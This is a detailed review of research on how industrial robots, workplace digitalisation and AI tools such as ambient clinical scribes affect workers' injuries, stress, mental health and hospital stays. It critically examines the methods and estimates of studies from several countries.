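Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023), in *Pain or Anxiety?*, studied manufacturing workers in China, which has more industrial robots than any other country. They calculated robot exposure for each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, with the same kind of formula that American researchers use for commuting zones. Both surveys follow individuals, but the equations include a constant for each prefecture, not for each worker, so the design is closer to the American one than to the German ones.

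Physical health improved with exposure. About 9.6 percent of workers had been ill or injured in the previous four weeks, and a one standard deviation increase in exposure lowered that share by about 0.7 percentage points. Muscle pain, rashes and coughs also became less common. Mental stress, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by about 0.05 points, or 9 percent of a standard deviation, but this estimate was only borderline significant. Using Japanese robot adoption as an instrumental variable gave a similar estimate for stress.

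The physical gains were clearest among workers under 42, and the extra stress was clearest among those aged 42 and over, at about 0.08 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that younger workers do more of the dangerous jobs and that older ones have less time to learn a new trade. It is unclear whether robots help one group and harm the other, because the two outcomes come from separate surveys of different people. The physical health survey ran from 2000 to 2015. The mental health survey ran from 2010 to 2016, when average exposure was about nine times as high. The stress estimate also rests on only 2,371 answers. Vasiakina and Dudel cite another Chinese study, by Yang and colleagues (2022), in which mental health improved as robots spread.

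### New digital tools and manual workers

Arntz, Findeisen and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Yet Sick of New Technologies?*, studied a wider range of equipment than robots. They asked 3,235 German employees how far their equipment had become "smart", meaning that it automatically exchanges information with other parts of the company to control or improve a process. Workers whose equipment had become smarter also reported more use of AI, big data and connected devices. Their work involved more mathematics, programming, customer contact and pressure.

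Workers took the survey once, in 2019, describing their tools and health at that time and recalling them for 2011. To help them remember 2011, interviewers first mentioned events such as the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The researchers compared workers in the same broad occupation who had similar tasks, pay, personality and earlier health.

Across all workers, smarter equipment had no clear effect on health. The results changed when Arntz and colleagues separated the third of workers with the most manual tasks from the rest, whom they call cognitive workers.

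| Effect of one standard deviation more digitalisation | Manual workers | Cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in self-rated health, 2011 to 2019 (10-point scale) | −0.24 points | +0.07 points (not clear) |
| Sick days in the past year | +7.7 days | −1.2 days (not clear) |

The whole sample averaged 12 sick days, so nearly eight more is a large effect. But that effect is for a one-standard-deviation increase in digitalisation, which is almost three times the average increase between 2011 and 2019. An average increase would imply just under three extra sick days for a manual worker and a fall of less than a tenth of a point in self-rated health.

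The main difficulty is that the comparison relies on workers' memories. A worker whose back hurts in 2019 may remember 2011 as better than it was, and may also exaggerate how much his equipment has changed. The survey counted sick days only for 2019, so the sick-day results do not compare workers with themselves over time. Ordinary computers showed no such pattern of harm among manual workers, which counts against the explanation that unwell people tend to complain about technology in general.

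Arntz and colleagues think the harm is more likely to come from the strain of learning complex tools than from fear of losing a job. Manual workers with smarter equipment were no more worried about their jobs than others, and social security records showed no loss of pay or employment. In support of the strain explanation, the researchers found that one standard deviation more digitalisation went with 10.5 more sick days among manual workers without recent training, but about three more among those with it. Healthier people may be more willing to attend courses, so the researchers also looked at what employers offered. Self-rated health fell less in firms that had expanded training in digital technology, although there was no clear difference in sick days.

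### Scores for automation risk

Other panel studies measure automation risk rather than the arrival of machines. In *From efficiency to illness* (2026), Vasiakina and Dudel did this for 24,381 German employees between 2013 and 2022. They classed a job as high risk if routine tasks made up more than 70 percent of the occupation. About 19 percent of the sample held such jobs, including office clerks, bank staff, warehouse workers and machine operators. In the main estimates, these workers had slightly worse self-rated health and were more likely to have taken sick leave, but they were no more anxious and no more likely to have seen a doctor.

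However, the main estimates mostly compare different people. Only 4.36 percent of the sample, or a little over 1,000 workers, ever moved into or out of the high-risk group, and Vasiakina and Dudel considered this too few to compare the same workers at different times. They still report that comparison as a check, and its results are rather different.

| Outcome | Headline estimate | Comparing workers with themselves |
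|---|---|---|
| Self-rated health (1 to 5) | −0.026 | −0.019 (borderline) |
| Health satisfaction (0 to 10) | −0.053 | −0.030 (not clear) |
| Anxiety (1 to 5) | +0.006 (not clear) | +0.026 |
| Saw a doctor in the past three months | +0.1 points (not clear) | +0.1 points (not clear) |
| Took any sick leave in the past year | +3.3 points | +0.8 points (not clear) |

The estimate for self-rated health is similar in both columns, but the estimate for sick leave is lower when workers are compared with themselves. The small number of movers doesn't fully explain this drop, because the 95 percent range for that comparison runs only from about −0.6 to 2.2 points. Most of the 3.3 points therefore probably reflects other differences between clerks or machine operators and everyone else. Vasiakina and Dudel found that the link with sick leave weakened steadily as they lowered the cut-off from 70 to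 30 percent routine tasks, and they interpret this as a dose-response effect of automation risk. The same pattern would also appear if the most routine jobs were harder on the body.

Anxiety changed in the opposite direction. Workers reported slightly more of it when their own job was in the high-risk group, by about 3 percent of a standard deviation. This could be chance, because the study tested five outcomes and few workers moved between risk groups. Researchers also update the risk scores only every three years, so some workers entered the high-risk group because their job got a new score, not because their work had changed.

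Vasiakina and Dudel conclude that automation risk causes minor complaints, since Germans can stay at home for up to three days without seeing a doctor. But their measure records only whether someone saw a doctor at all, as 65 percent had, so it would not show an increase from one appointment to five. They also excluded disabled people, which removes some of those whose health had suffered most.

In *People versus Machines*, Lordan and Stringer (2022) used a national household panel in Australia to compare the same workers as they moved into or out of automatable jobs. According to Vasiakina and Dudel's summary, the study counted a job as automatable if it was in the top third for routine task intensity, and found no effect on overall mental health or life satisfaction across all workers. Lordan and Stringer did find small harm to both in some industries, particularly those with higher automation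 risk, such as manufacturing. No age or other demographic group was consistently worse off. The harm faded after a year in the job, which fits difficulty settling into a dull new job better than fear of replacement, because the risk of replacement remains.

The strongest link with anxiety comes from a French study, *Displaced or depressed?* (Blasco, Rochut and Rouland, 2024), of 13,544 employees surveyed about their working conditions in 2013 and 2016. It classed a job as automatable if the worker described repetitive tasks, a pace set externally and detailed instructions that left no freedom. About 19 percent of workers had such a job, with the share ranging from under 1 percent of teachers to 59 percent of checkout assistants. Workers in automatable jobs were 3.2 percentage points more likely to have had a major depressive episode or an anxiety disorder, based on a standard set of psychiatric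 questions. People aged 29 to 49 and those with a mid-level education were the most affected.

Only the 2016 survey asked these psychiatric questions, so Blasco and colleagues could not measure how each worker's answers changed. They matched every worker in an automatable job with similar people in other jobs, using age, education, income, occupation, working conditions and health in 2013. Matching on earlier health makes this better than a single survey, but a depressed worker might still describe the same job as more repetitive and more tightly controlled than a colleague would.

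The definition is a larger problem, because repetitive work at a forced pace could make people anxious even without automation. Blasco and colleagues found that workers in automatable jobs were more likely to feel insecure, to expect to need new skills and to fear an unwanted move, which is some evidence that the future worries them. But they also reported more intense work. The 3.2 points include both the fear of automation and the harm done by the job itself, and automating the job would end that harm.

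Studies of risk scores show that people in routine jobs have somewhat worse health on several measures, but much of the difference may have little to do with machines. These studies therefore can't settle the disagreement about robots in Germany.

### Job protection as an explanation

Gihleb and colleagues found more mentally unhealthy days in American areas exposed to robots but no clear mental harm in Germany, and they attribute the difference to the two countries' labour markets. In the German research they cite, by Dauth and colleagues (2021), factory employment shrank mainly because fewer young people entered it, while service jobs grew. Exposed factory workers who retrained had a lower risk of unemployment. Osea Giuntella, who co-wrote the American and German study, told HealthDay in *Are Workplace Robots Bringing Mental Harm to U.S. Workers?* (2022) that Americans fear for their jobs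 because of "a less protective labor market".

The comparison of the two countries doesn't test this explanation, though it is plausible, since a worker who can't easily lose a job has less to fear from a robot. The American figures count bad days among all adults in an area, while the German ones measure the satisfaction of individual workers and the burden of their occupations. The standard deviations aren't comparable either, because the American one describes differences between area averages, which are much smaller than differences between people. The results could therefore differ in this way even if robots had the same effect in both countries.

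Evidence from within Europe also fits poorly with the explanation that job protection limits the harm to workers' mental health. Abeliansky and colleagues found that worry about job security was a main route to worse mental health in Germany, where protection should have reduced that worry. Blasco and colleagues found insecurity and anxiety in France, which has strict rules on dismissal. Protection might have made these effects smaller, but no study here measures that.

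The argument also relies on Dauth and colleagues' findings about what happened to jobs. Growth in services could have produced these findings even without protective employment laws. To isolate the effect of employment protection, researchers would need to ask the same health questions in several countries, or compare workers in one country before and after it changed its dismissal rules.

Some of the harm may not depend on job security. The manual workers studied by Arntz and colleagues kept their jobs and pay and were no more afraid of losing them, yet their health declined. Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in German firms, made no measurable difference to this decline. Support from supervisors may have reduced sick leave, and training reduced it more.

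## Stress and wellbeing among workers who use AI

Researchers who study AI and health measure either which occupations AI could affect or which workers use it, and the two measures can give very different figures. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80 percent of employees work in occupations where generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. In the paper's own 2023 data on Finnish employees, only 9 percent worked with AI of any kind.

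Several of the main studies use data from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI at work was then mostly software that recognised speech and images, translated text or found patterns in data. Findings about such tools may not hold for a chatbot that drafts a clerk's letters.

### Occupations exposed to earlier AI

In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), Giuntella, König and Stella used the German panel from the robot study to compare workers in occupations exposed and unexposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. They found no sizeable harm to mental health, and exposed workers' self-rated health and satisfaction with their health improved somewhat. In *AI and Worker Well-Being* (2025), Nakavachara links the improvement to reduced physical strain. The German data end two years before ChatGPT's release, so the result does not cover generative AI.

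An earlier draft reported worse outcomes for workers. According to IZA's *How exposure to artificial intelligence affects worker well-being* (2023), a summary from a German labour research institute, workers exposed to AI had become less satisfied with their jobs and lives since AI adoption picked up in 2015, and more worried about job security and money. The draft also found no effect on mental health, anxiety or depression. This result is firmer than those on satisfaction and worry because it appears in both versions.

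Duran-Vanegas and Tuda (2025), in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labour Market Outcomes and Well-Being*, applied a similar method to an Australian household panel. They counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median on an index of AI's potential to affect its tasks, then compared how exposed and unexposed workers' answers changed after 2016. They found no clear difference in how general health, mental health or job stress changed up to 2022. Exposed workers became slightly less satisfied with their job security, by 0.03 standard deviations, but felt freer to decide how to do their work.

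In one check, Duran-Vanegas and Tuda repeated the analysis using the occupation each person had held before 2010, so that nobody could move into or out of the exposed group in response to AI. Unlike in the main analysis, exposed workers' mental health scores fell relative to other people's. They modelled this check on the German study, so the findings from the two countries agree less well than the main results suggest.

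In Australia, 45 percent of the exposed group had a university degree, compared with 10 percent of the unexposed group. The years after 2016 include the pandemic, which affected office workers very differently from shop and factory workers. Duran-Vanegas and Tuda tested whether the pandemic could explain their results for hours, pay and satisfaction, but they did not run this test for mental health.

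### Less stress in a second German survey

In *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress*, Koch and Lodefalk (2025) found that Germans in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to report rising stress. They used a telephone survey of about 20,000 workers in 2012 and a different 20,000 in 2018. Interviewers asked whether stress and work pressure had increased, stayed the same or decreased over the past two years. The share reporting an increase fell from 48 percent in 2012 to 42 percent in 2018.

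The researchers compared people with similar pay, education, industry and size of workplace. The link between AI exposure and stress was stronger in 2018 than in 2012, as we would expect if AI caused it, because the technology improved a great deal in between. But the question is about change in stress, so a nurse who was under severe pressure in both 2016 and 2018 counts as having no increase.

In the working-paper version, Koch and Lodefalk (2024) found the link between AI exposure and lower stress only where firms had recently introduced new computer programs, machines or production methods. This makes it less likely that stress was lower in AI-exposed occupations for unrelated reasons. However, the researchers had no question about AI itself, so the new technology might not have involved AI. A new program could have been payroll software, for example. Exposure to AI and robots together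 accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the variation in who reported more stress.

Lodefalk's university announced the study under the title *AI reduces stress in work with multiple or new tasks*, and Lodefalk said the finding held "at least for one group of employees". The estimates don't clearly support limiting it to that group. The coefficient on AI exposure was −0.033 for workers who faced new tasks and −0.025 for those who did not, and in 2018 it was larger for those who did not. The group without new tasks had only 2,377 people, so its estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero or to show that AI affected them any differently.

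### Asking users what AI did to them

Nakavachara used OECD surveys that identify AI users directly. The surveys covered manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took place in January and February 2022, again before ChatGPT was released. Nakavachara included only people whose employers had adopted AI, and about 73 percent of them used it themselves.

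AI users were 12.8 percentage points more likely than non-users to think AI had improved mental health at work. The gap was 21.3 points for enjoyment of the job and 9.2 points for physical health and safety. People born between 1981 and 1996 reported the broadest benefits, and those born before 1965 reported few.

These gaps are weak evidence that AI made anyone healthier. Users reported how they thought AI had changed their mental health, so they had to guess how they would have felt without it. Non-users answered a different question, about other workers in their company. People who were satisfied with their jobs were 19 points more likely to credit AI with better mental health, a bigger gap than between users and non-users.

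Nakavachara also grouped "worsened" with "no effect" and "don't know", which could hide harm. Suppose that 50 of every 100 users report an improvement and 30 report worsening, compared with 37 and 5 of every 100 non-users. This method would show the 13-point difference in improvement but not the 25-point difference in worsening.

### Two Finnish studies

*AI and Stress* (Dang and Huynh, 2026) found that AI use at work raised the probability of reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points, or 25.6 percent of the baseline. These figures imply that about 17 percent of comparable workers reported stress without AI and about 22 percent with it. Bryson and colleagues, who also studied Finland, found no systematic link between AI use and job satisfaction, but they did find higher engagement among some users.

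Bryson and colleagues used Statistics Finland's 2023 survey of working life, which 5,742 employees answered, a response rate of 71 percent. Respondents were asked whether their workplace used AI, such as chatbots, speech recognition, machine vision or machine translation, and whether they were personally involved with it, so the answers do not separate generative AI from older kinds. They rated their job satisfaction separately and did not have to judge how AI had affected them. The engagement score combined responses to three statements about feeling enthusiastic, energetic and happy when absorbed in work.

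| Group | Controls | Job satisfaction (1 to 5) | Work engagement (standardised score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally involved with AI | None | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| Personally involved with AI | Worker and job traits | +0.05 (not clear) | +0.10 |
| AI an essential part of the job | None | +0.18 (borderline) | +0.40 |
| AI an essential part of the job | Worker and job traits | +0.14 (borderline) | +0.31 |

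The first two rows compare AI users with people in workplaces without AI, and the last two compare them with people who don't use it. Much of the raw advantage disappears with controls because AI users are more often managers and professionals, who tend to like their jobs more anyway. Bryson and colleagues warn that they could have missed a real link because so few people used AI. For all users together, though, the 95 percent range for satisfaction runs from about −0.04 to 0.14 points, so a large average fall is unlikely. The warning applies much more to the last two rows, which are based on only 99 people who fully agreed that AI was essential to their work.

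The two Finnish studies both adjust for measured differences between AI users and non-users. Dang and Huynh used propensity score matching, which estimates each worker's probability of using AI from their other characteristics and compares users with non-users who had a similar probability. Bryson and colleagues used a regression that adjusted for occupation, education, industry, remote work and other traits. Neither method removes unmeasured differences. Bryson and colleagues also adjusted for self-rated health. If AI damaged workers' health and that made them less satisfied, this adjustment would remove part of the harm from the estimate.

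The difference in what the studies measured probably explains more of the contrast. Dang and Huynh attribute the extra stress to more intense work, and found that AI users did more unpaid work and became more absorbed in their tasks. Absorption is close to what Bryson and colleagues count as engagement. Someone who stays late, unpaid, to finish an interesting task with a chatbot could score as engaged in one study and stressed in the other, without being any less satisfied with the job. Researchers could test this by measuring stress, engagement and unpaid hours in the same workers.

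Dang and Huynh found the extra stress mainly among men, union members, non-supervisors and employees of medium-sized workplaces. There is no obvious reason why these groups should suffer most, and a study that splits its sample in several ways will often find some differences by chance.

Fear of replacement does not seem to be the main cause. Dang and Huynh found no effect on job insecurity. In the surveys that Bryson and colleagues used, 7.9 percent of employees in 2018 and 7.8 percent in 2023 thought that technology might soon replace their work. In 2023, however, the share was 15.5 percent among AI users and 5.4 percent among people in workplaces without AI. Much of this gap may reflect the kinds of jobs in which people use AI. Workers who had this fear in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to change occupation or lose their jobs over the next five years, except for a rise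 in unemployment in 2020.

Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's high trust and strong safety nets may soften the psychological effects of new technology. A study of one country can't test this, and Dang and Huynh's finding of a quarter more stress makes it less convincing.

Research from other countries often uses employees' reviews on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers. People choose whether to post these reviews, so those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. Bryson and colleagues cite two studies of such reviews in which satisfaction was highest at moderate AI exposure and lower at high exposure. They found no such decline among the heaviest users in their own data, but 99 people are too few to rule it out.

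### AI as a manager

Some employers use AI to direct workers rather than assist them. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026), a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, measured exposure to AI systems together with automated work allocation and tracking. Employees with more exposure reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. The study did not find good evidence that strain or a sense of threat explained the link.

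The combined measure of exposure makes the result hard to apply. A translator who chooses to use a chatbot and a warehouse picker whose software sets the pace both count as exposed, although we would expect AI to affect them differently. Separate estimates for using AI and for being supervised by it would be more useful.

### Randomised trials with doctors

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI tool, so the groups with and without it differ at the start only by luck. The trials that measured burnout tested AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft a medical note for the doctor to check and correct. Paperwork is a large part of a doctor's day. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a study in which doctors spent 49 percent of their office time on records and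 desk work, and another hour or two on it in the evening.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. For two months, one group had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another had access to its rival Nabla, and a third worked as usual. A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, included 66 practitioners over 24 weeks. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, the researchers randomly divided them into three waves of six weeks. Everyone eventually received the scribe, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The Wisconsin figures below come from *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review.

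| | DAX Copilot, Los Angeles | Nabla, Los Angeles | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | −1.7% (not clear) | −9.5% | −0.36 hours a day |
| Work exhaustion | −0.32 points | −0.23 points (borderline) | −0.44 points |

The Los Angeles exhaustion scale runs from 0 to 4, so these improvements are modest. On a broader burnout and work environment questionnaire, scored from 10 to 50, both groups with a scribe improved by nearly 3 points more than the group without one. The Wisconsin trial found no clear gain in professional fulfilment. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, another 2026 review, lists a third randomised trial, in which clinicians switched conditions partway through. That trial also found less burnout and less time on notes.

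DAX users in Los Angeles reported the larger fall in exhaustion, although the tool saved them no measurable time. Checking a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from scratch, even if it takes as long. But the doctors knew whether they had received a scribe, and people who get a tool they wanted may answer more positively for a while. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the effect of regular use could be larger than these averages. Burnout was a secondary outcome in this trial, and the researchers call for larger trials to confirm the result.

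The Wisconsin researchers received no money from the company that makes the AI scribe. In their slides for *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Afshar and Baumann list the university hospital and a federal research grant as their funders and say that they bought the software licences.

Studies without random assignment have reported larger improvements. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) covered 263 clinicians in six American health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9 percent to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no comparison group, and some clinicians may have started using the scribe during an unusually bad month and would have felt better by the next one anyway.

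### How far the trials generalise

Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of clinical AI with 2,885 health professionals. Pooling three studies of AI scribes, they estimated an average fall in exhaustion of 0.35 points. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably lie, ran from a fall of 1.03 points to a rise of 0.33, so a hospital that buys a scribe can't be confident that its staff will feel less exhausted. They also estimated that scribes halved the odds of burnout, but that estimate comes from before-and-after studies, not randomised trials, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

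Most of the participants volunteered to try the tools early, worked in American outpatient clinics and used the scribes for three months or less. Gong and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American physicians using AI rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. As use spreads, more users will be people who did not ask for the technology. Managers could also use any time saved to book more patients, and a short trial would probably miss that change.

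The results don't carry over well to other kinds of AI, even within medicine. Gong and colleagues found mixed results or heavier workloads with AI that reads scans or advises on treatment. In one study they cite, a tool for predicting sepsis in children increased clinicians' perceived workload and tired them with its alerts. Gong and colleagues suggest that checking a machine's output can be demanding in itself, but none of the studies measured that burden with a validated questionnaire.

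An AI scribe takes over a chore that many doctors dislike and leaves them with the work they trained for. Other workers may lose the easy part of their day. Koch and Lodefalk cite case studies in manufacturing and finance by Milanez (2023), who warned that automating routine tasks can remove the breaks they provide and leave faster, more complex work. The trials with doctors are therefore weak evidence about a call centre where a chatbot answers the simple questions and passes only the angry customers to staff.

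### Generative AI and health records

All the health results for AI so far depend on workers' own answers. No study yet appears to link the use of generative AI to sick leave, prescriptions or hospital care. *Artificial intelligence in the workplace*, the protocol for a review of AI and workers' health that its team plans to keep updating, calls the need for evidence urgent.

The closest study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), covers pay and hours. It linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to administrative employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, it ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or recorded hours, although employers had begun to reorganise tasks around the technology. Lost work and income, which may explain part of the harm from robots in parts of the United States, had therefore probably not yet hurt many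 Danish workers in exposed occupations.

Recorded hours would not include the unpaid work that Dang and Huynh found in Finland, and earnings would not show whether people sleep badly. To find out, researchers could link the same Danish survey answers to pharmacy records and check whether chatbot users began buying more antidepressants or sleeping pills than similar non-users.

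## US records of injuries, hospital stays and deaths

Researchers have also studied Americans' health using employers' injury reports, hospital records and death certificates, which don't rely on survey answers. But the records in these studies don't show whether a person worked near a robot, so researchers again compare places by their estimated robot exposure.

### Injuries that employers report

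From 1996 to 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, collected injury reports from about 80,000 workplaces a year. Gihleb and colleagues used the 445,562 reports from 2005 to 2011. OSHA mostly asked larger employers in dangerous industries and chose some plants because of their injury records, so these workplaces aren't typical, but their injury rates by industry closely match the official national figures.

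Each report gives the number of injuries and illnesses as a rate:

**Injury rate = (cases in the year ÷ hours worked by all employees) × 200,000**

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. The table shows the estimates that use the European instrument.

| Type of case | Average per 100 workers | Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | As a share of the average |
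|---|---|---|---|
| All injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 | −16% |
| Days away from work, lighter duties or a job transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 | −20% |
| Days away from work only | 2.15 | +0.13 (not clear) | +6% (not clear) |

Exposure actually rose by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation over these years, which implies about 0.32 fewer injuries per 100 workers, or 4.5 percent fewer.

Because the outcome is a rate, a smaller workforce can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose a plant with 100 workers has seven injuries a year. If robots replace 20 workers and the other 80 get hurt as often as before, injuries fall to 5.6 but the rate is still 7 per 100. However, a lower rate doesn't prove that the remaining workers are safer. If the 20 who left were welders who had three of the seven injuries, the other 80 have four, and the rate falls to 5 per 100 even though nobody's job has become less dangerous.

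Almost all of the fall is in milder cases. Cases leading only to lighter duties or a job transfer fell by 0.97 per 100 workers, nearly half their average (the second-to-last row of the table minus the last). Cases with days away from work did not fall, and the 95 percent range excludes a drop of more than about 6 percent.

Robots may prevent strains, which often lead to lighter duties, without preventing falls or crushed hands. But the same pattern could appear without any improvement in safety. If robots have taken over a plant's simple tasks, the plant may have no light work for injured workers and may send them home instead. Workers who fear for their jobs may also stop reporting injuries they can work through, but an injury that keeps them at home is harder to hide.

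The overall fall in reported injuries is fairly well established. Gihleb and colleagues found a fall of 1.75 cases per 100 workers in manufacturing, but no clear effect in services, trade or transport, which use few robots. When they compared each workplace with itself over time, the fall was 1.08 cases, close to the main estimate, so it doesn't come from safer workplaces entering the sample. The result also passed checks on earlier trends and the recession, which are missing for mentally unhealthy days.

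### Deaths at work

Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, studied fatal and nonfatal injuries in 33 states from 1996 to 2010. Their injury data came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about nonfatal injuries and counts deaths by combining death certificates, news reports, compensation claims and OSHA reports.

US robot counts by industry begin only in 2004, so the researchers measured each state's exposure using European robot counts and the state's 1970 industry mix. They used this measure directly, whereas other studies use it as an instrument. A 10 percent increase in the measure is about 0.17 robots per 1,000 workers.

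| Type of injury | Average rate | Effect of 10 percent more exposure |
|---|---|---|
| All nonfatal injuries | 5.16 per 100 workers | −0.9% |
| Lighter duties or a job transfer | 1.06 per 100 workers | −2.4% |
| Days away from work | 1.54 per 100 workers | −0.3% (not clear) |
| Fatal injuries | 4.35 per 100,000 workers | +1.3% |

In the nonfatal results, as in the OSHA data, lighter-duty cases fell clearly but cases with days away from work did not. Ang and colleagues calculate that the OSHA result equals 2.1 percent fewer injuries for the same 10 percent rise in exposure, more than twice their own estimate. Factories accounted for 58 percent of the OSHA reports but about 16 percent of jobs in the 33 states, so an effect confined to factories should look larger in the OSHA data.

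The rise in deaths is less certain. Without controls for unemployment and the share of manufacturing jobs, the estimated rise is only 0.5 to 0.7 percent, and chance could explain it more easily. A direct estimate based on American robot numbers, without the European data, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Accidents with robots can explain at most a small part of the estimated rise in deaths. Ang and colleagues calculate that the growth in robots between 1996 and 2010 caused 634 additional deaths, which they divide by 15 to get 42 a year. But they estimated a change in the annual death rate, which implies about 634 additional deaths in 2010 alone. They cite a search of federal records by Layne (2023) that found only 41 deaths involving robots between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. The search probably missed some cases, but accidents with robots could account for several hundred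 deaths a year only if it missed nearly all of them.

The recorded causes also suggest that robots were not responsible for the additional deaths. Well over half involved vehicles, a category that includes forklifts and other factory vehicles but also cars, lorries and aircraft. Deaths involving machinery, where robot accidents are often recorded, did not clearly change. Ang and colleagues emphasise a 3.5 percent rise in deaths involving tools, instruments and equipment, but that category includes ladders and firearms, and the rise is no longer clear in their analysis of all the states.

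Some displaced factory workers may instead have moved into more dangerous work, such as driving lorries. The researchers controlled for manufacturing's share of jobs, but not for which jobs replaced those in manufacturing. European evidence loosely fits this explanation. ITIF (2025) summarises an Italian study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 countries between 2011 and 2019, in which a 10 percent increase in robots per worker was associated with 1.96 percent fewer injuries and 0.07 percent fewer deaths. Because the study covered only manufacturing, it would not have counted deaths among workers who had moved to other industries.

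Fatal injuries rose clearly among workers aged 45 to 54 and those aged 65 and over, but not among those aged 55 to 64. If older workers had more trouble adapting to robots, as Ang and colleagues suggest, we would expect a rise in that group too.

Ang and colleagues also estimate that the monetary cost of the additional deaths cancels 14 to 27 percent of the benefit from fewer injuries, or 24 to 47 percent if each injury is valued at its medical and hiring costs. Dividing both amounts by 15 doesn't change these percentages. However, the percentages depend on the uncertain rise in deaths and on the assumption that avoiding a case of lighter duties is worth as much as avoiding an average injury.

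### What the hospital records contain

Ang and colleagues took their hospital data from the Nationwide Inpatient Sample, which covers every stay at about a fifth of American community hospitals, drawn at random each year. Each record lists the patient's diagnoses, age, sex and insurer, but not their occupation or whether they had a job. The data run from 1993 to 2011, and the main analysis covers stays between 1996 and 2010 by patients aged 18 to 65. From 2012 the survey sampled individual stays instead of whole hospitals, so researchers could no longer count all the stays at each hospital.

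The researchers gave each hospital the robot exposure of the commuting zone around it. They then compared its number of stays with its own numbers in other years, adjusting for changes in the area's population, economy and exposure to Chinese imports. This method has several weaknesses:

- A factory worker who travels to a large city for treatment counts towards the city's exposure, not that of their home area.
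- The outcome is a count of stays, not a rate per resident, so it can fall because patients choose another hospital.
- The usable data leave out Michigan, Ohio, Indiana and Tennessee, where much of the American car industry is.

The last of these restricts what the results can show about the places with the most robots. Michigan has the highest exposure of any state.

### Hospital stays for injuries

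A 10 percent rise in exposure to robots, or about 0.15 robots per 1,000 workers, lowered the number of hospital stays for injuries by 2.4 percent. This effect is too large to come from safer workplaces alone. It implies that robot growth between 1996 and 2010 cut all injury stays among working-age adults by about a sixth, including stays after road crashes and falls at home. So even though hospitals don't rely on employers to report injuries, the estimate doesn't necessarily rule out that workers stopped reporting them.

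Ang and colleagues argue that the hospital and workplace estimates are consistent. Using the same division by 15, they calculate about 7,000 fewer injury stays and 33,000 fewer workplace injuries a year, which they consider reasonable because about 30 percent of workplace injuries lead to days away from work. However, their own estimate for days away implies only about 2,900 fewer such cases a year, much less than 30 percent of the fall in workplace injuries. Almost anyone who needs a hospital bed also misses work, so most of the fall in hospital stays must have another source, unless the true fall in days-away cases was much larger than the estimate.

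They also looked separately at patients with private insurance, because most insured workers had coverage through an employer. Hospital stays for injuries fell by 1.9 percent in this group. This result is also inconclusive, because people who lose a job often lose their insurance with it, so stays among privately insured patients could fall even if just as many people were getting hurt.

### Mental illness, alcohol and drugs in hospital records

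The same study found that 10 percent more exposure reduced stays involving alcohol abuse by 1.8 percent. Stays involving mental disorders fell by 1.2 percent, a borderline result. The researchers also grouped alcohol, drugs and suicide attempts as "despair-related" conditions, following the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton. Stays for these conditions fell by 1.1 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

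According to the paper's abstract, these benefits went to the young, while middle-aged people had more hospital stays, particularly for despair-related conditions. The detailed estimates by age support the claim about the young but not the one about the middle-aged. The table shows these estimates as the effect of a 10 percent rise in exposure.

| Age | Injuries | Mental disorders | Alcohol, drugs and suicide attempts |
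|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | −4.8% | −3.6% | −4.3% |
| 25–34 | −2.8% | −3.4% | −4.2% |
| 35–44 | −1.9% | −1.2% (not clear) | −1.0% (not clear) |
| 45–54 | −1.5% | −0.3% (not clear) | +1.1% (not clear) |
| 55–65 | −1.0% (borderline) | −0.3% (not clear) | +0.3% (not clear) |

Stays for mental disorders did not rise at any age, and the small rises in despair-related stays after 45 could easily be due to chance. Stays fell among younger adults but did not clearly fall among middle-aged adults. This difference is not evidence that robots made middle-aged people ill.

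The text of the paper does report rises for two narrower conditions. Among people aged 45 to 54, hospital stays for opioid abuse rose by 3.2 percent and stays for suicide attempts by 1.7 percent, with smaller rises among those aged 55 to 65. These two results may partly describe the same patients. Ang and colleagues' codes for suicide attempts include accidental drug poisoning, so an unintended opioid overdose can count as both. Suicide attempts are also the only outcome for which the paper's check found some sign of a different trend before 1996.

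The clearest rise in hospital stays for mental disorders appears when patients are grouped by race rather than age. These stays increased by about 1.9 percent among white patients and fell by about 3 percent among others. Total stays also rose among white patients, by 1.8 percent, so the increase in mental health stays may be part of a general increase in hospital use.

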